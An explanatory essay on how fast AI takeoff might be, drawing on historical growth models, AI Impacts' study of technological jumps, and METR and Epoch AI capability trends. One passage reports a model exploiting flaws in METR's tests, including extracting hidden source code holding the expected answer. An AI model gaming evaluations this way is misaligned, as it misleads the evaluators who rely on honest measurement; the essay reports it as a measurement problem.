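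Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. In his theoretical model, growth can end in collapse if the economy uses up natural resources it depends on. He describes his own view as a conventional forecast of slow growth plus a small chance of something extreme. This is a much weaker claim than the date of 2047 suggests, and it doesn't favour either fast or gradual takeoff.

### The trouble with the ancient figures

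Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* assesses the evidence for continuous acceleration. He traces Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also examines archaeological records that use the number of radiocarbon-dated objects as a proxy for population. Several show a burst of growth in one region at one time. He concludes that a one-off change around the industrial revolution explains the evidence at least as well as a long accelerating trend.

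The result is sensitive to the population estimate for AD 1. Kremer's main source gives 170 million people, which implies that population grew by 0.037% a year over the previous 10,000 years and by 0.061% a year over the next 1,500, a clear acceleration. If the true population was 50% higher, at 255 million, the rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, and growth slowed down. An error of that size is quite possible, since the other estimates in Kremer's appendix range from 133 million to 300 million.

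Hanson's series has a similar weakness. His estimate of half a million people in 750,000 BC comes from a paper by the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss. Roodman multiplied the paper's figures for land area and population density and got 9.65 million. When he wrote to Weiss, Weiss readily assumed the paper contained an error. Roodman went back to older figures because the newer ones were not clearly better.

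He also tested how errors in the ancient data would affect his results. He lowered all the early figures and then raised them all, by up to a factor of 2.7 for the oldest. $B$ moved only between 0.49 and 0.62, and the date of infinity between 2050 and 2043. But this test shifts the whole early record in the same direction, so it doesn't address the possibility that the AD 1 figure is too low while its neighbours are about right. That error would change the growth rates on both sides of AD 1.

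In a long reply beneath Garfinkel's post, Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are probably too noisy to show acceleration, but thought that without them people would mostly fall back on what they already believed. He considered continuous acceleration the better starting assumption, since three separate exponential curves need more parameters and the growth rate has clearly risen since 1500. He also distrusted radiocarbon data as a guide to population when people were changing how they lived and what they left behind. He thought only China's population record was good enough to count as evidence by itself, and that an accelerating curve with plenty of random variation fit it well.

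Kremer's figures for China show how large the random shocks to a single accelerating curve would have to be. China had 53 million people in AD 1 and 50 million in 800. Eight centuries without growth can fit an accelerating curve if the shocks are large enough, but they can then fit many other curves too. The rise since 1500 doesn't settle the matter either, because a single slow transition would also make growth accelerate for several centuries.

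Roodman mainly objected that Garfinkel had tested the wrong hypothesis. Garfinkel mostly tested whether $B$ was equal to one, but any $B$ above zero means acceleration. Garfinkel agreed that the criticism was valid. However, the value of $B$ matters a great deal for takeoff speed. Starting from 3% annual growth, a curve with $B$ equal to 0.1 takes more than 300 years to reach infinity, and for most of that time it would look like ordinary exponential growth.

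Roodman's and Garfinkel's views were otherwise closer than their models were. Roodman found it quite plausible that growth accelerated in episodes and that the last one is behind us. Garfinkel thought that someone who knew only that the growth rate had jumped twice should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%. He didn't think the past was a series of exponential curves. Among the alternatives to continuous acceleration, he found it most likely that growth in each era was irregular, with a rough upper limit on its rate.

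### Doubts about the mechanism

Data problems aside, the loop between people and ideas might not have been strong enough to accelerate growth. Garfinkel found that Kremer's model may no longer predict acceleration if one of its main parameters is estimated from recent data. The formula $B = 1 - f\beta$ shows how this can happen. A study of American research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others, as Roodman reports it, implies that $\beta$ is about 3.1. If land accounted for a third of output, $B$ is −0.03, which means no acceleration. If land accounted for a tenth, $B$ is 0.69. Nobody knows land's share in ancient economies well enough to choose between these values, and the difficulty of modern research may be a poor guide to how hard it was to improve a plough.

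Garfinkel also suspects that the model overstates how much invention contributed to growth before modern times. Population can rise without new ideas when farmers take familiar crops to new land. He also doubts that a larger population explains most of the difference between growth in 10,000 BC and in 1950, by which time institutions, culture and sources of energy had changed too.

Roodman answers that economists count all of these as technology, since they affect how much a society produces from given inputs. More people might also mean more societies trying out different laws and customs, which others could copy. Defining technology this broadly makes the model more flexible but harder to test, because the model then makes a definite prediction only when it ties the rate of output-raising changes to population. For most of history, the data can't establish that relationship.

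### The slowdown since about 1960

World population grew by about 2% a year in the 1960s, its fastest rate ever, and has grown more slowly since. By 2019 it had reached 7.7 billion. Kremer's line gives growth of about 4% a year at that population, but actual growth was about 1%.

Kremer expected a slowdown of this kind, though his line leaves it out. In the fuller version of his model, technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, so income per person rises. Richer parents have fewer children, probably because their time is worth more and they spend more on each child's education. The loop then breaks because extra output no longer leads to extra people. According to figures Roodman cites, women worldwide had about five children on average in the early 1950s and about two and a half in the late 2010s.

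In the formula, human labour now counts, like land, as an input that doesn't grow with the economy. Wages are about two thirds of income in rich countries, so $f$ is now perhaps 0.7. With $\beta$ at 3.1, $B$ is about −1.2. The growth rate should then fall as technology advances, unless the number of researchers keeps rising for some other reason. That number has risen for decades as more people went to university and more countries took part in research, but that cannot go on forever.

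Falling fertility doesn't fully explain the slowdown. In Kremer's model, technology should keep accelerating for some time after birth rates start to fall, because the population is still growing. But productivity growth in rich countries was flat or declining in the decades after the Second World War. Ideas must also have been getting harder to find, or something else must have held growth back. In the United States, income per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, even though population growth fell from 2.9% to 0.7%. Roodman thinks nobody has a natural theory of why growth should be so steady.

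If the industrial revolution was a one-off transition, growth would have levelled off even if families had stayed large. The slowdown therefore fits both accounts of the past, but they differ on what would happen if the number of workers and researchers started to grow with output again.

### Replacing people with machines

Tom Davidson's Open Philanthropy report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), which predates his work on takeoff speeds, develops the argument that AI could make this happen. If AI systems could do the work that people do, including research, extra output would buy chips to run more of them, and they would produce more ideas. Davidson finds it plausible but far from certain that this would make world output grow by more than 30% a year before 2100.

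He also calculated that Roodman's model gives an even chance of growth reaching this threshold of 30% a year by 2043. But the model doesn't represent AI or birth rates separately, and it assumes that the loop has been working all along, which the last 60 years contradict. Its date is therefore a poor forecast of when AI will restore the loop. Models of this broad kind are more useful for asking what would happen afterwards.

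*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, gives three reasons to expect growth about ten times as fast as today's if AI can replace human labour broadly. First, the economy could again accumulate workers. Doubling workers, machines and buildings roughly doubles output, and better technology adds to that, so each round of investment adds more output than the last. Second, the AI workforce could expand very quickly. Third, automating many jobs quickly would greatly raise output, even without new ideas.

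The first reason corresponds to a fall in $f$. With labour no longer fixed, only land, minerals and similar inputs remain. The result is very sensitive to how important they are:

| Share of output from fixed inputs | $B$, if $\beta$ is 3.1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | −0.24 |
| 0.7 (people still needed) | −1.17 |

Raising the share from 0.1 to 0.4 changes the answer from strong acceleration to none. The estimate of $\beta$ is just as important, and it comes from human research. Copies of one AI system may tend to have the same ideas and so duplicate one another's research, which would lower $B$ further. Whether AI research can sustain such a loop without the rest of the economy is a narrower question with its own evidence.

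### Bottlenecks

The formula also assumes that producers can easily swap one input for another, which they often can't. A factory with unlimited designers but one electrician is limited by the electrician, and as other inputs get cheaper, the electrician's share of the cost rises. In the formula, $f$ then grows over time and $B$ falls.

A simple case shows how much depends on this. Suppose AI does some tasks in unlimited quantity at no cost, while people do the rest exactly as before. Let $h$ be the share of spending that went to the human tasks at the start, and let $\sigma$ be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of task can replace another. If $\sigma$ is below one, output can rise at most by a factor of

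$$h^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

| Share of tasks AI takes over | Hard to substitute ($\sigma$ = 0.25) | Moderate ($\sigma$ = 0.5) | Easier ($\sigma$ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 90% | 2.2 times | 10 times | 10,000 times |
| 99% | 4.6 times | 100 times | 100 million times |

At moderate substitution, automating 90% of tasks raises output tenfold. Spread over 20 years, that adds about 12 percentage points a year to growth, which would be extraordinary but well short of 30%. Growth then slows to the pace of the remaining human tasks. If substitution is hard, even automating 99% of tasks adds less output than the twentieth century did. Economists disagree about $\sigma$ for broad categories of work, and it may differ for tasks that nobody has tried to automate yet.

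This limit vanishes if AI can do every task, including physical ones, but governments may still restrict AI, power stations take years to build, and some experiments can't be hurried. Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections, including regulation, bottlenecks in production and the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and think most are unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can substitute for most human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. That seems fair, because explosive growth requires every objection to fail. If each of the nine had an independent 10% chance of stopping it, the chance that at least one would do so is about 60%.

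### What the past can add to the argument

A reader could reject every figure from before 1800 and still accept the argument about AI labour. It rests on the claims that AI can do most human work, that companies can build more AI as they earn more, and that scarce inputs don't hold growth back too much. Ancient population estimates are not evidence for or against the first claim.

The historical record shows that growth rates have changed enormously before, so today's 3% isn't fixed. The isolated regions provide some evidence that the number of people working on ideas matters. If the loop between output, people and ideas drove past growth, restoring it should have a large effect. But the evidence that it did so before 1700 is weak, and a single industrial transition would also produce the excellent fit after 1700.

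Neither the data nor the growth models settle how fast takeoff would be once AI can replace workers. The speed depends heavily on the price of an AI worker, including its chips, power supply and any robot body. Suppose owners reinvest half of what their AI workers produce, and the equipment never wears out. If an AI worker costs as much as it produces in ten years, the workforce grows by 5% a year and doubles about every 14 years. If it costs two years' output, the workforce grows by 25% a year and doubles about every three years, and if it costs six months' output, the workforce doubles every year.

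Christiano thinks that even a rapid expansion of this kind would probably count as gradual. In his reply to Garfinkel, he imagines an automated part of the economy that doubles every one to two years. When it makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to yearly growth, and a year or two later it adds about ten. World output would then double over four years before it first doubled in one year. For a fast takeoff, the automated part would have to grow much faster, or begin to affect output only after it had become very capable.

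## How often past technologies advanced in jumps

World output reflects thousands of technologies, so it can grow smoothly even when a few of them advance suddenly. AI might likewise improve suddenly on an important measure without any early sign in the economy. Researchers at AI Impacts, for which Kokotajlo searched the record of world output, spent several years examining individual technologies to see how often such jumps had happened.

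### How AI Impacts measured a jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, though a summary post also gives the number of trends as 37. According to AI Impacts (2019), the researchers collected around ninety suggestions of abrupt progress by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with sudden rises. They never finished investigating about fifty of the suggestions. For the others, they picked specific measures, preferring those with available data.

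They expressed the size of each jump in years of earlier progress:

$$\text{jump} = \frac{\text{new record} - \text{old record}}{\text{earlier progress per year}} - \text{years since the old record}$$

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and is now at 800. It has made 100 years of progress in five years, which is a jump of 95 years. If the measure had been growing by a steady percentage instead, the calculation would use logarithms. Because the calculation subtracts the years elapsed, a century without progress followed by a century's worth of progress at once doesn't count as a jump.

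*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events that caused large, robust jumps. AI Impacts called a jump large if it equaled at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and robust if a researcher judged that the new record clearly departed from any plausible continuation of the earlier ones.

| Event | Year | Measure | Jump, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | over 1,000 |
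| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Greatest altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
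| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Five more events caused robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. They include the Eiffel Tower (54 years in the height of the tallest existing freestanding structure), the Fairey Delta 2 jet of 1956 (19 years in airspeed), metal pellets launched into space in 1957 (35 years in altitude) and the Burj Khalifa (90 years in building height).

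Some of the ten jumps had little practical effect. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and eventually sold it to lay telegraph cable. The first transatlantic telegraph cable failed after about a month. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

Some very important inventions caused no jump that the researchers could find. Penicillin did not shift American syphilis deaths from their earlier trend, partly because an effective though unpleasant treatment already existed. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* also reports no jump from the Haber process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser.

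### How thin records inflate the numbers

AI Impacts' altitude series shows how strongly a jump's size depends on what researchers know about earlier centuries. A balloon reached 4,000 metres in 1784, and another reached 7,280 metres in 1803. AI Impacts counts the second flight as a jump of 1,693 years. The rate behind that figure can be worked out as follows:

1. The record rose by 3,280 metres in 19 years.
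2. For the jump to be 1,693 years, that rise must equal 1,693 + 19 = 1,712 years of earlier progress.
3. The earlier rate was therefore 3,280 / 1,712, or about 1.9 metres a year.
4. At that rate it takes about 2,100 years to reach 4,000 metres, so the trend must start in antiquity.

Hardly anyone measured altitudes for most of that time. If a balloonist had reached 6,000 metres in 1795 and nobody wrote it down, the earlier rate would be about 2.9 metres a year, and the 1803 flight would be a jump of about 440 years at that rate. If the trend began with the first balloon flights in 1783, the jump would disappear, because the record rose by thousands of metres in about a year and then by only 3,280 metres in the next nineteen years.

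Neither balloon flight is among the ten robust cases, so the researchers' judgement removed some of these artefacts, but it can't remove all of them. Grace compares the Paris Gun's altitude of about 25 miles with a previous record of about one mile, also set by a German gun. The Paris Gun reached only about six times as high as the balloon of 1803. The Eiffel Tower is a jump of about 10,000 years in the height of the tallest structure ever built, because nobody built anything taller than the pyramids for nearly four thousand years.

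The size of a jump also depends on which curve is used for the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing by a fixed amount or a fixed percentage each year. But the largest British warships had been growing faster and faster, close to a hyperbola that would reach infinity in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead. Nobody built a bigger ship for about forty years, so the hyperbolic growth stopped shortly before the curve reached infinity.

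### From cases to a rate

Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 (32%) had a large robust one. AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the 32% is not the rate for technology in general. It calls the figure a loose upper bound. Four of the ten large events came from three closely related measures of speed across the Atlantic, so the ten are not independent pieces of evidence.

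Grace gives three other rates, the highest about a hundred times the lowest. On average, a trend had a large robust jump about once in a thousand years. About 1.4% of new records were jumps of this kind, but they were so large that they accounted for 14% of all progress.

The 14% figure is the most relevant to takeoff. If human-level ability is a point on some scale of AI progress, AI could pass it gradually or in the middle of a jump. In these trends, a given level of progress had about a one in seven chance of falling within a large robust jump. The figure is probably lower for ordinary technologies, given how AI Impacts chose its cases.

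Faster progress may also follow jumps. Grace counts 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and rose by 5.7 degrees a year after the jump of 1987. Grace says the link between jumps and changes in rate was a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, the period just after a jump could be more dangerous than the jump itself.

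Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to get a fairer sample by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, whose editors were presumably not looking for jumps. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity in their progress, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the sample.

This method covers technologies for which nobody has good data, but it relies heavily on one person's judgement. Sempere suspects that his interest in jumps led him to see too many. For example, he counted transistors as a big discontinuity, but the number of computations a dollar could buy rose at almost the same rate before and after the 1959 invention of the MOSFET, now the dominant type of transistor. AI Impacts had already measured progress in seven of the technologies that he thought had plausibly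 had a big jump, and found jumps in three. If the same ratio holds for all 12 of his cases, about five of the 50 technologies had a jump, which is close to his own rough estimate that 10% of technologies have a large robust jump at some point.

Sempere mentioned his 24% figure in a comment on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a December 2021 transcript in which the participants repeatedly mentioned a 5% chance. Both figures can be right, because a technology may jump at some point in its history without jumping at the time that matters, which for takeoff is when AI approaches human level. Sempere guessed that AI had a 30% chance of ever having a large robust jump and, if it was that kind of technology, a 2% chance of having one in any given year. On those figures, the chance of at least one such jump in a particular decade is about 5.5%.

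### Well-funded measures and smooth totals

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about what this history implies for AI. Christiano expected AI to develop like computers, aircraft, cars, solar panels and almost every other technology of the last few centuries. He said Yudkowsky was in effect predicting that AI would develop like nuclear weapons.

Christiano thinks big jumps mostly happen while few people are working on a technology, when it is usually too crude to matter. As it becomes valuable, many well-funded teams compete to improve it. They soon use up the easy improvements, and each later one adds only a little. He attributed the sudden leap in Go-playing programs to how little had been invested in them before.

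Christiano's argument therefore depends on heavy spending before AI becomes extremely powerful. In an earlier session with Yudkowsky, he guessed that this spending would be trillions of dollars. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total research spending leapt from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

Yudkowsky replied that world output is smooth because it adds up more small things than almost any other measure, and because bottlenecks limit how much an improvement in one stage of production can raise output. A technology could therefore change abruptly without visibly affecting the total, until it became powerful enough to bypass the rest of the economy.

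He also rejected the idea that a nearly finished technology has nearly the same effect as a finished one. Someone with 95% of what it takes to build a self-replicating organism gets less than 10% of the impact. The physicists who built the first reactor in Chicago had a nearly critical one an hour before it went critical, which is very little warning.

Aircraft support parts of both arguments. Yudkowsky cited the Wright brothers' first aeroplane of 1903, which flew when earlier machines had not. Christiano answered that it had to become much better before it was important. In a later discussion with both of them, Cotra explained that Christiano's view predicts smooth progress in things that many people are trying to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, but not in how high a machine can fly if hardly anyone is working on that.

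From 1903 to 1919, aircraft gradually got faster and flew further, but they did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping. In 1919 one did, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The record jumped by the equivalent of more than three centuries of progress at the earlier rate, though anyone following the range of aircraft could have seen this coming. Ships still carried most transatlantic passengers until the late 1950s, so travel changed less suddenly than the record did.

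Grace finds the same pattern in ballistic missiles. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to reach around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The first one to do so was bound to break the speed record by a huge margin, even if rockets had improved smoothly until then. AI could have similar thresholds. If a system can replace a researcher only once it can complete every step of a long research project without help, steady improvement on the individual steps might suddenly change what it can do alone. But developers who measured the steps would have some warning.

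Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for Christiano. The best chemical explosives released about twice as much energy per kilogram as TNT, and the first nuclear bombs released about 4,500 times as much. Christiano granted that the bomb was a more abrupt advance than almost anything else, but he pointed to its cost. Grace puts the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, at about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Christiano thought it would have taken a few more years and tens of billions more dollars before the bomb greatly increased the destruction or deterrence a dollar could buy. AI Impacts likewise found no clear improvement in the cost-effectiveness of explosives, though it calls the evidence weak.

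Yudkowsky objected that someone can always find a graph on which nuclear weapons fit the existing trend, such as destruction per dollar across the munitions industry. That criticism is fair if the measure is chosen after the event, and Christiano's best defence is that he named the kind of measure in advance. But even with smooth progress in cost-effectiveness, the United States had a weapon that no rival could match for four years, which is the kind of lead that people fear from a fast takeoff.

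The wider data favour Christiano on where jumps occur. AI Impacts separated features of a product, such as a ship's size, from measures closer to its purpose, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps each. The six measures of product performance averaged 0.3 jumps each, none of them large, and the three measures of overall value had none. But these samples are small, and value is harder to measure, so AI Impacts may have missed some jumps.

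In the discussion between Christiano and colleagues, Shulman concluded that progress usually comes from many contributions rather than a few large ones. He expects AI progress to accelerate dramatically once AI starts improving its own hardware and software, but he thinks it unlikely that an unprecedented leap in algorithms would also happen at just that time. Yudkowsky doubts that trends in bridge length are evidence about how intelligence scales.

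### Computing power as an input

Computing power, one input to AI, has been growing exponentially, which is another reason to doubt the comparison with ships and bridges. Ngo argues that this growth can either smooth out or amplify the effect of a new idea. This argument also affects how to interpret a jump measured in years.

Suppose developers use four times as much computing power each year, and someone finds a method that gets the same results with a tenth as much. Without the method, developers would have reached those results about 1.7 years later by using more chips. A method that needed only a thousandth as much computing power would put them five years ahead. Neither would count as even a moderate discontinuity, because AI Impacts sets the threshold at ten years.

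The size of a jump, measured in years of earlier progress, depends on how fast the field was already advancing. Chemical explosives took about a thousand years to become four times as powerful for their weight. Nuclear bombs were then about 2,250 times as powerful for their weight as the best chemical explosives. That is between five and six further quadruplings, or more than five thousand years of progress at the old rate. In a field where computing power quadruples every year, a 2,250-fold gain in efficiency would equal less than six years of progress. AI could therefore make a jump as large as the nuclear one and still look smooth by this measure. But six years of AI progress arriving at once could give whoever had it an enormous advantage.

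Growth in computing power could instead increase the effect of an idea found late. If researchers found an idea ten years after they could have, they would first apply it with about a million times as much computing power as they had at the earlier date. Grace suggests that something similar happened with nuclear weapons, which were already worth developing on a huge scale by the time scientists understood that they were possible. A shipbuilder who discovers a better hull ten years late has only slightly larger ships to use it on, so we could not learn from the history of ships how much a similar delay could matter in AI.

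## Measured trends in AI capability

Trends in AI capability can be studied directly, without comparing AI to ships and explosives. But the record is short, and AI capability has no natural unit like metres or knots. The best systems soon score near the maximum on most tests, and scores on the harder tests that follow are not directly comparable with the old ones. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, have each tried to combine many tests into one long series.

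### How METR measures a time horizon

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an example of how scores on one test can fail to predict progress on another. Someone looking at speech-recognition scores in 2013 might have guessed the scores for 2015, but could not have foreseen that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. METR puts very different tests on one scale by how long each task takes a skilled human. The tasks take a software developer anywhere from a few seconds to more than eight hours.

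Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* and METR's own tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describe the method:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. It runs each AI model several times on every task.
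3. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of task length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, and $k$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $k$ is 0.6, the model's 80% horizon is a fifth as long as its 50% horizon.

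A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
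| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first four rows come from January 2026, when METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons. The correction lowered them by up to 20%, which is about a month of progress at the recent pace. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction.

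In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its task suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR has measured how long humans take on just five of those. If a model completes most of the hardest tasks, few remain that could show the limit of its ability.

Cheating also makes capability harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model tried to exploit flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had run with the same basic software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored these attempts.

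### Whether progress has accelerated

METR gives different doubling times for different periods:

| Period | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new suite's row for 2019 uses the old suite's estimates for models released before 2023. Both suites show faster progress in later years, but how much faster depends on the tasks. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line between them steeper.

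METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) instead estimated this relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. A small improvement could therefore take a model from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, while going from 30 minutes to five hours would take a much larger improvement. GPT-4 had a horizon in this range, so trends that start in 2023 or 2024 probably exaggerate the acceleration.

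This can't explain all of it, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a horizon of more than 30 minutes, and its successor Opus 4.5, nine months later, had one over five times as long. That is a doubling about every 113 days, still much faster than the long-run trend, although both horizon estimates have wide error margins.

Errors in measuring how long tasks take humans affect the trend's slope less than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertain times and failed human attempts. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number shifts the trend line without changing its slope. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger professionals,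 though this is untested. Their faster times would make long tasks look shorter than they are, so recent horizons would be too low and the true doubling time would be shorter than estimated.

Even a steady trend can look faster in some years than in others. In August 2025, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Greenblatt had thought that much heavier use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, might produce an eight-hour horizon by then, but METR's estimate for GPT-5 was about two hours and 17 minutes. He also saw no very large jump from the bigger training runs.

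Forecasts based on the longer trend then turned out too low. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she explains that by March she thought this much too conservative because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. Opus 4.6 had double the horizon of a model released two months earlier, but Lee (2026) cautions in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that its uncertainty interval was so wide that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

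### From a day's work to a month's

A person who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. Going from a 12-hour horizon to a 167-hour one takes $\log_2(167/12) = 3.8$ doublings, which would take about two years at 196 days per doubling or about eleven months at 89 days. If we count from the release of Opus 4.6, AI would complete half of month-long tasks like METR's in early 2028 on the slower trend and in January 2027 on the faster one.

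| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doublings needed | At 196 days | At 131 days | At 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 5.0 | 2.7 years | 21 months | 15 months |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 2 years | 16 months | 11 months |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | 9 months | 6 months | 4 months |

The choice of window changes the answer by more than a factor of two, and the data don't determine which window to use. A longer window includes more models but requires assuming that progress in 2019 and in 2026 came from the same process. A shorter one gives more weight to recent methods and to a few noisy points. Uncertainty about Opus 4.6's horizon matters even more than the slope for this target, but the slope matters most for more distant targets because any error in it adds up with each doubling.

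All of these dates are calculated with a constant doubling time, so none of them is an estimate of takeoff speed. METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves for models released from 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. That is evidence against strong acceleration in those years, though most of the data behind the 89-day estimate came later. Forecasters also use time horizons to calibrate models of AI speeding up its own research, where a small difference in slope can have much larger effects.

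### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from dozens of benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Epoch AI assumes that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ follows

$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. It estimates all of these together from the known scores. Models need not have taken the same tests. If an old model and a middling one share an easy test, and the middling one shares a hard test with a new model, the index can compare the old model with the new one.

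GPT-4 scored about 126 on this index in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 about 142 in December 2024, GPT-5 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about eight points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. A later estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI measured a rise of 16.4 points a year for its own models since August 2025.

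Progress in public models seems to have sped up once, around the time developers began training them to reason at length before answering, and then continued at the new pace. It is less clear whether this is true of unpublished models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found a second acceleration at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the assessment's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

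Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could support the view that Mythos was a single step up and the rate of progress didn't change, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. The distinction matters because a faster rate keeps widening the gap from the old trend, while a single step soon stops adding to it. METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, but with considerable uncertainty, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

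Even this acceleration is small by the standard AI Impacts used for other technologies. Making 1.9 years of progress in one year puts Anthropic 0.9 years ahead of the earlier trend, while AI Impacts required ten years for a moderate discontinuity.

However, the index has no natural unit. Stretching the top of the scale would keep every model in the same order but make steady progress look like acceleration. The ECI is therefore better evidence that progress measured by these benchmarks changed pace than that any property of the models grew twice as fast.

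### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

An average over many tests can rise steadily even if every ability it measures appears suddenly. Suppose a benchmark covers 100 skills, each of which a model either has or lacks, and models acquire them at random times over five years. The average rises by about 20 points a year, with small fluctuations. But the score for each skill stays at 0 until it jumps to 100, so earlier scores on a skill don't show when models will acquire it.

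Results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy, came close to this pattern. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, solved about 5% of the puzzles, and OpenAI's o3 solved about 76% that December. The ECI showed no comparable leap because the puzzles were only one of its many tests.

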